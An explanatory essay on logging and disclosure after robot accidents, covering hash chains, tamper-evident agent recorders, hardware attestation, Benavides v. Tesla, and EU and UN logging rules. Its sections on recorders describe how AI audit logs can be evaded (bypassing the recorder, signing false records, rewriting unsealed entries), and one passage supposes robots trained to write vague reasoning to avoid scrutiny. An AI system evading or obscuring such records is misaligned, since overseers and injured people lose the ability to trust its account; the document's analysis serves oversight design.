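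The Tempe crash shows that finding the faulty component doesn't always establish who was responsible. Uber's software misclassified the woman, but the investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, based on evidence from outside the software's log.

A legal presumption may determine who has to prove a point, but investigators still need evidence about the people involved. For the tea robot, this evidence would include the contracts, the developer's test results, earlier complaints and the integrator's reasons for leaving out the finger sensor. A recorder can supply a small part of it by logging who installed or postponed each update, who changed a safety limit and which warnings the robot gave the user.

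## Protecting the record and requiring its disclosure

The developer, the integrator and the care company in the tea accident could each lose money because of what the robot's log contains, and one of them probably stores it. The injured guest therefore needs assurance that nobody has altered the log, and a legal right to see it. Engineers have reliable ways to detect later changes, but these can't show that an entry was true when it was written. The law on access is less settled, and none of the main rules mentions text that a robot generates.

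### How a hash chain reveals an edit

In the draft standard, Winfield and his co-authors specify a 64-bit non-cryptographic hash function for each record's checksum. A hash function turns any data into a short code of fixed length, and non-cryptographic ones are built for speed rather than resistance to forgery. The draft leaves the choice of function open and reserves only eight hexadecimal characters for the result, which hold 32 bits. At either length, an employee who changed "ibuprofen" to "paracetamol" in the log could rerun the function and store a matching checksum.

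A stronger hash function would not solve this on its own, since the employee could run that one too. A hash chain makes forgery harder by feeding each entry's hash into the next. If cᵢ is the content of entry i and H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, the hash of that entry is

hᵢ = H(i, cᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Real SHA-256 codes have 64 hexadecimal characters, and there is no known practical way to find two inputs that give the same code. The example below, about a care robot that named the wrong drug, uses invented four-character codes.

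| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:03:07.5, text: pick up the ibuprofen bottle | 0000 | 7A1C |
| 2 | 14:03:09.0, gripper closes to 31 mm | 7A1C | D40E |
| 3 | 14:03:11.5, text: put the bottle on the tray | D40E | 52B9 |

Suppose the employee changes the drug in entry 1 to paracetamol. The entry's hash becomes 91F3, which doesn't match the 7A1C stored in entry 2. The employee can write 91F3 into entry 2, but this changes entry 2's own hash, so it no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. Once the employee has updated entry 3 as well, the log is consistent again, but its final hash is C7D2 instead of 52B9. An investigator can detect the forgery only if someone outside the company had already received 52B9, such as an insurer whose server collects the latest hash every minute.

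If the codes match, the three entries have the same content and order as when the insurer received the hash. They may still be false, since the chain would be valid even if the gripper sensor had wrongly reported 31 mm. The log may also be incomplete without showing it, because an event that never reached the recorder leaves no gap in the numbering.

### Tests of tamper-evident recorders

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, added two protections to a hash chain for software agents. Their recorder divides events into groups of 100 and combines the hashes in each group, pair by pair, until one hash remains. It then publishes that hash, linked to the previous group's, on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no party to a dispute controls. The researchers tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions and counted how often the recorder's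 checks detected the tampering.

| Tampering | Chain alone | Chain and group codes | With publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the final event, because no later entry contained its hash. This gap is serious in an accident log, where the final entry may be the most important. In the case in the last row, a company could show one version of the log to the police and another to its insurer, and both would pass every internal check. Only a code published earlier would expose the second version. The tests used the researchers' own attacks, with one run for each position, so they confirm that the method works as intended but don't measure how well it would resist a skilled attacker.

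The recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The researchers estimated that publishing the codes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain. At that rate, publishing the codes for a care robot that writes two texts a second would cost about $4 a day.

It would also take 50 seconds to fill each group, and anyone who took control of the robot's computer before a group closed could rewrite the texts in it. The whole accident might happen within that time. A manufacturer could reduce the risk by having the recorder close the group and send out its code as soon as it detects a collision or someone presses the stop button.

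Bindschaedler and colleagues also acknowledge that their recorder can't detect an action that bypasses it or an event that the operator withholds before a group closes. The operator can delay publication, and if the log's content is lost, the published code proves only that a log existed.

Li (2026), in *Traceable World State*, tested a hash chain on data from 103 simulated episodes of the humanoid robot Unitree G1. The log recorded changes in the robot's picture of its surroundings. The chain revealed all 412 corruptions Li introduced and took up 1.72% more space than a plain log. But the prototype checks the whole chain before it adds an entry, so it slows down as the log grows. Adding 500 entries one at a time took 52 seconds. If that trend continued, a robot writing two texts a second would outpace the recorder after about ten minutes. Checking entries in batches would avoid this, and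 Li lists it among the changes needed before real use.

The evaluation in *NovaFabric* shows that an unaltered record can still mislead. Its recorder for software agents signs each record, adds a trusted timestamp and enters it in a public-style, append-only log. Verification correctly rejected records with an altered field, a missing seal or a changed timestamp. But the records contained on average 65% of the kinds of evidence that ten test scenarios called for. Some of the missing kinds were events that the recorder could not capture, so the figure doesn't mean that it lost 35% of events. An earlier version recorded no network calls, file events or human approvals, while appearing to work normally. An investigator relying on its sealed record could have concluded that no person had approved an action when someone had.

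Replays exposed a similar problem. The recorder could supply the model's stored responses but not the responses of the tools the agent had used, so eight of ten replays tried to contact real machines and never finished. The replay reports still counted the tool calls as served from the record, and a seal would have preserved that false count. The October 2026 edition of *NovaFabric* describes a later release that can supply some recorded tool results and has a seal that also covers file names, but it gives no new test results.

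According to the evaluation, whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. A robot's manufacturer might hold that key.

### A recorder sealed by someone else

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares a software agent's signed record to a logbook kept by the crew. Even if the crew is honest and careful, a reader has to take its word. A flight recorder is easier to trust because another company builds and seals it and an independent investigator opens it.

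Sokolov proposes bringing some of this independence to software logs with a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers. As the computer starts, it sends the chip a hash of each software component. On a robot, these would need to include a hash of the model's weights. When the recorder stores an output, the chip signs a statement that combines the component hashes with the output's hash and a random number from an outside examiner. The examiner checks that the component hashes match the approved versions and uses the random number to confirm that the statement isn't an old one.

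In Sokolov's four tests, the examiner's software accepted a correct statement, reported a mismatch when the model's hash had changed, identified a reused old statement, and rejected a forged output presented with a genuine statement. The tests were only a demonstration, because they simulated the chip in software and used a made-up value in place of a real model's hash.

Such a chip would help with one of the main gaps in the draft standard, which has no field for the exact model. After the tea accident, it could show whether the robot was running the version the developer had tested or an older one. Investigators would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the chip would not show whether the finger sensor was accurate or whether the text guided the pour.

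Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using similar hardware to guard against omissions from the record. A chip could show that the robot was running approved software that sends every command through the recorder, which would make it much harder for an operator to turn off the recorder unnoticed.

### Benavides v. Tesla

None of these methods helps an injured person who can't get the log. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance engaged ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the vehicle. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla.

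Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla's servers a package of video and other data, then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it could not find the package. An outside expert for the plaintiffs eventually recovered data from the car's computer showing that the upload had happened, and Tesla then located the package. The company denied hiding it on purpose. The plaintiffs used the data to reconstruct what the car's software had detected before the impact.

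In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal.

American courts can already order a company to hand over relevant data, but the plaintiffs suing Tesla first had to prove that the data existed, and they needed the physical car and an unusual expert to do it. A hash held by an insurer would have made this much easier by showing that the car created a record at a particular time, even if only Tesla could read it. A manufacturer could also keep the copy on the robot until after telling the owner that the upload is complete.

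The same problem would arise with a robot's text. If a care robot sent its reasoning traces to the developer and kept only joint positions, the hospital might not know that the traces existed.

### Logging duties in Europe

Several European and United Nations rules bear on whether such a record exists and who may see it.

| Rule | Applies from | Main requirement | Subtask text |
|---|---|---|---|
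| EU AI Act | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products | High-risk systems log relevant events | Arguably covered |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Certain machines record safety-related decisions | Covered only if it is part of a safety function |
| EU Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026, for products sold after that date | Defendants disclose relevant evidence | Covered if the defendant has it |
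| EU Data Act | 12 September 2025 | Users can obtain data from connected products | Open to dispute |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | January 2021 | Cars with automated lane keeping record set events | Not covered |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must include events relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring the system after its sale. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 sets a similar duty for the organisation using the system. None of these articles lists the data a robot must record or how often. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic protection for the logs either.

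These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them and changed how they apply to robots. Pala (2026) reports the two new dates in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*.

Most robot arms count as machinery. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt machinery and several other regulated products from the AI Act because existing safety law already covered them. The final text made a narrower change, moving machinery to the part of the Act where most duties apply only through the law for that sector, according to the recital quoted by EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks.

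The protection should therefore return through the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online commentary, explains that the European Commission must add the AI Act's high-risk requirements to that regulation, and that the additions should apply by 2 August 2028. They include Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so unless another law covers the hospital, the developer of a care robot might have to keep its logs while the hospital would not. Products such as toys stay under the AI Act, but a Council of the EU text allows the Commission to limit the duties that apply to them where product law already gives equivalent protection.

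A regulator could reasonably argue that the wording of Article 12 covers subtask text. Text that names the wrong drug, for example, is relevant to identifying a risk and may be the earliest sign of the error. A manufacturer could reply that joint positions and collision alarms are enough. The Commission could settle the matter by naming the planner's output when it writes the requirements for machinery. No rule currently requires a manufacturer to build a robot that generates text.

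Article 73, also on the list, may be more useful for replays. It requires a provider to inform the authorities before changing a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of a serious incident's causes. Overwriting the old weights with an update would be one such change.

The Machinery Regulation has its own recording rule in Annex III for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software that performs a safety function, and the data must remain available for one year. The Regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear whether a trained network whose weights no longer change would qualify.

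The phrase "safety function" narrows the rule further. It means a function that protects people from a risk, such as software that stops an arm when a person comes too close. The rule would cover the decision to clip a command, but probably not the subtask text "pick up the paracetamol bottle", even though choosing the wrong bottle could kill a patient. The rule would be more likely to cover subtask text that the robot used to choose between stopping and continuing.

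The Regulation also has manufacturers keep the record only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the safety requirements, so the guest's lawyer has no right to it under this rule. A separate requirement to log versions of safety software for five years would help investigators identify an updated guard, but might not cover the model that writes the text. The Regulation excludes many domestic appliances that come under other EU safety rules, so it may not apply to a robot sold for home use.

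### Disclosure to an injured person

The Product Liability Directive helps the guest more. It treats software as a product and allows claims against the software's developer. Once the guest has presented enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The Directive doesn't list which data are eligible, so subtask text, reasoning traces and the full prompt could all qualify. The court can also require the defendant to present this evidence in an understandable form, which is important when a log is full of manufacturer-defined codes.

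If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The defendant can rebut this presumption. It covers only the defect, so the guest would normally still have to show that the defect caused the scald, although courts can presume this too when the harm is typical of the defect.

Another presumption may matter more for learned robots. Suppose the developer hands over everything, but the guest still can't show why the model wrote that it was holding the cup. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the guest needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption with replays. A court should be cautious about replays that only the developer could run, and could ask an independent expert to repeat them.

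The Directive doesn't require anyone to record anything, so if the robot had overwritten its text before the guest complained, there would be nothing to disclose. But according to a recital, a court can presume a product defective if it is missing a log that EU or national law required. A manufacturer whose robot stored no events at all would clearly risk this presumption, but one whose robot stored joint positions and no text might not, because the logging duties are vaguely worded.

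The Directive would also have only partly solved the problem in *Benavides*, because a judge can penalise a company for withholding a file only after someone has shown that the file probably exists.

The Data Act offers a quicker route because it doesn't require a lawsuit. It gives the user of a connected product, meaning its owner or renter, access to data the product generates. The care company could therefore request sensor readings, but the guest could not. The Act's recitals exclude information that a company derives from such data with complex proprietary algorithms. A manufacturer might cite this to withhold reasoning traces, arguing that a model inferred them from the camera images. The hospital could reply that the subtask is an instruction the robot used in operation, much like a demanded joint position.

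### The rules for automated cars

UN Regulation No. 157 is much more specific than any of these laws. It covers cars that can keep their lane without the driver's constant attention, and requires a data storage system that shows whether the driver or the car was in control. The system records when automated driving starts and stops, when the car prompts the driver to take over, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. It also logs detected collisions and severe faults, with the time of each event and the software version. It must hold at least 2,500 entries, or roughly six months of use, and protect them against manipulation.

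This record would not contain the object labels that explained the Tempe crash, or a driving model's text about a pedestrian. It could show that the car was in control when it hit someone, but not what the software had detected. Many new cars also have a separate event data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. It doesn't store the software's reasons either.

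The Regulation is still a useful model for robots because it requires every manufacturer to record the same events. A similar rule for care robots could require them to log each change of subtask, along with the image that led to it and the model version. Manufacturers could still use models that reason without text, as long as they recorded the images and actions instead.

### Privacy and trade secrets

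A complete record of a care robot's text would describe someone's home life in detail, and might include sentences such as "The resident is in the bathroom and her hands are shaking". Video reveals more, but text is much easier to search. An employer with a warehouse robot's log could find every sentence about a worker who had stopped moving, without watching any footage. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to text about an identifiable person and gives health information extra protection.

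The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Bindschaedler and colleagues reduce the conflict by putting a hash of each event in the chain and storing the content elsewhere, encrypted with its own key. An operator can then destroy the keys, which makes the content unreadable but leaves the chain intact. The researchers don't claim that this would always satisfy the GDPR.

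Separate keys also allow limited disclosure. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only the keys to those three. In the tea accident, that would keep the household's other conversations private. But the operator shouldn't be the only one choosing the events, since it could release "Pour the tea" and hold back the earlier prompt whose list of completed steps explains the error. A court or an independent examiner could instead set the time period to be disclosed.

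Software that removes private details can also damage evidence. The filter tested in *NovaFabric* removed all 14 kinds of password and access key planted in the evaluation, but it also deleted three of nine harmless items, including the codes identifying a software version and a run. After the developer changed the rules, the filter kept all nine. On a robot, a filter with the same fault could delete the fingerprint of the model's weights.

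Manufacturers have their own reasons to keep prompts and reasoning traces secret. These can reveal how a product works, and a competitor could use them to train its own model. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave raw reasoning out of their recorder and store the action the model proposed instead. They argue that raw reasoning takes different forms in different models, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a model's supplier may forbid customers to log it.

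This compromise would keep most subtask text, since a subtask is a proposed action, but it would remove much of what makes a reasoning trace useful. In the tea accident, such a recorder would store "Pour the tea" and omit the false statement about holding the cup. Encrypting the reasoning would be better than omitting it. The Product Liability Directive already allows courts to protect trade secrets during a case, for example by limiting who can see a document.

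### Separating safety investigation from blame

Aviation has faced a similar conflict over pilots' conversations. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, investigators must look for ways to prevent accidents rather than for someone to blame. The reasoning is that pilots, mechanics and managers will say more if their words are unlikely to be used in a prosecution.

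Cockpit voice recordings have particularly strong protection. American law forbids the NTSB to release them to the public and allows it to publish only relevant parts of a transcript. A party to a lawsuit can obtain a recording only if a judge has reviewed it in private and decided that the published parts aren't enough for a fair trial. The NTSB's conclusions about an accident are also inadmissible in a civil claim for damages, although courts can use its investigators' factual findings. Under a comparable European rule, an authority can release a recording if the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations.

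There is a good case for giving robots' logs the same protection. A manufacturer that expects every recorded sentence to be used in court has a reason to record as little as possible. It could switch to a model that reasons without text, or train its robot to write vague sentences such as "Proceed with care". Pilots might also stop talking if they feared the recorder, but a manufacturer could make its whole fleet less informative with one software update. Protection might also encourage companies to share records of near misses, which rarely lead to lawsuits but could reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

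The case against confidentiality is stronger where an injured person has no other evidence. International law makes airlines compensate passengers for many injuries up to a fixed limit without proof of fault, so a passenger often doesn't need the cockpit recording. The guest in the tea accident must prove a defect or persuade a court to presume one. If only safety investigators could see the log, the guest would be in much the same position as the *Benavides* plaintiffs before the data turned up. Aviation also has independent state investigators who can collect the evidence and publish the facts. Most places have no such body for household robots, so confidentiality would leave only the manufacturer with a full account of what happened.

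The comparison with pilots is also limited, because a robot has no privacy to protect and can't be afraid to speak. Although its text consists of sentences, it is machine output, which makes it more like flight data than a conversation. American law already restricts access to cockpit voice recordings more tightly than to flight data.

A reasonable arrangement would keep statements to safety investigators confidential, along with the voices of residents and staff recorded by the robot's microphones, unless a judge decided otherwise. Courts could obtain the robot's text, images and joint data under privacy safeguards. The manufacturer would still have an incentive to avoid generating text, so a logging rule would also have to specify the images, prompts and actions that every robot must keep.

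Britain has begun to create the separate investigating body this arrangement needs, though only for vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who examine incidents to reduce future risks, without deciding who was to blame. If a similar inspector investigated the tea accident, an employee of the care company could explain why the update had been delayed for three weeks, and the interview could not be used as evidence against the company. The guest's lawyer could still obtain the log showing which version was running.
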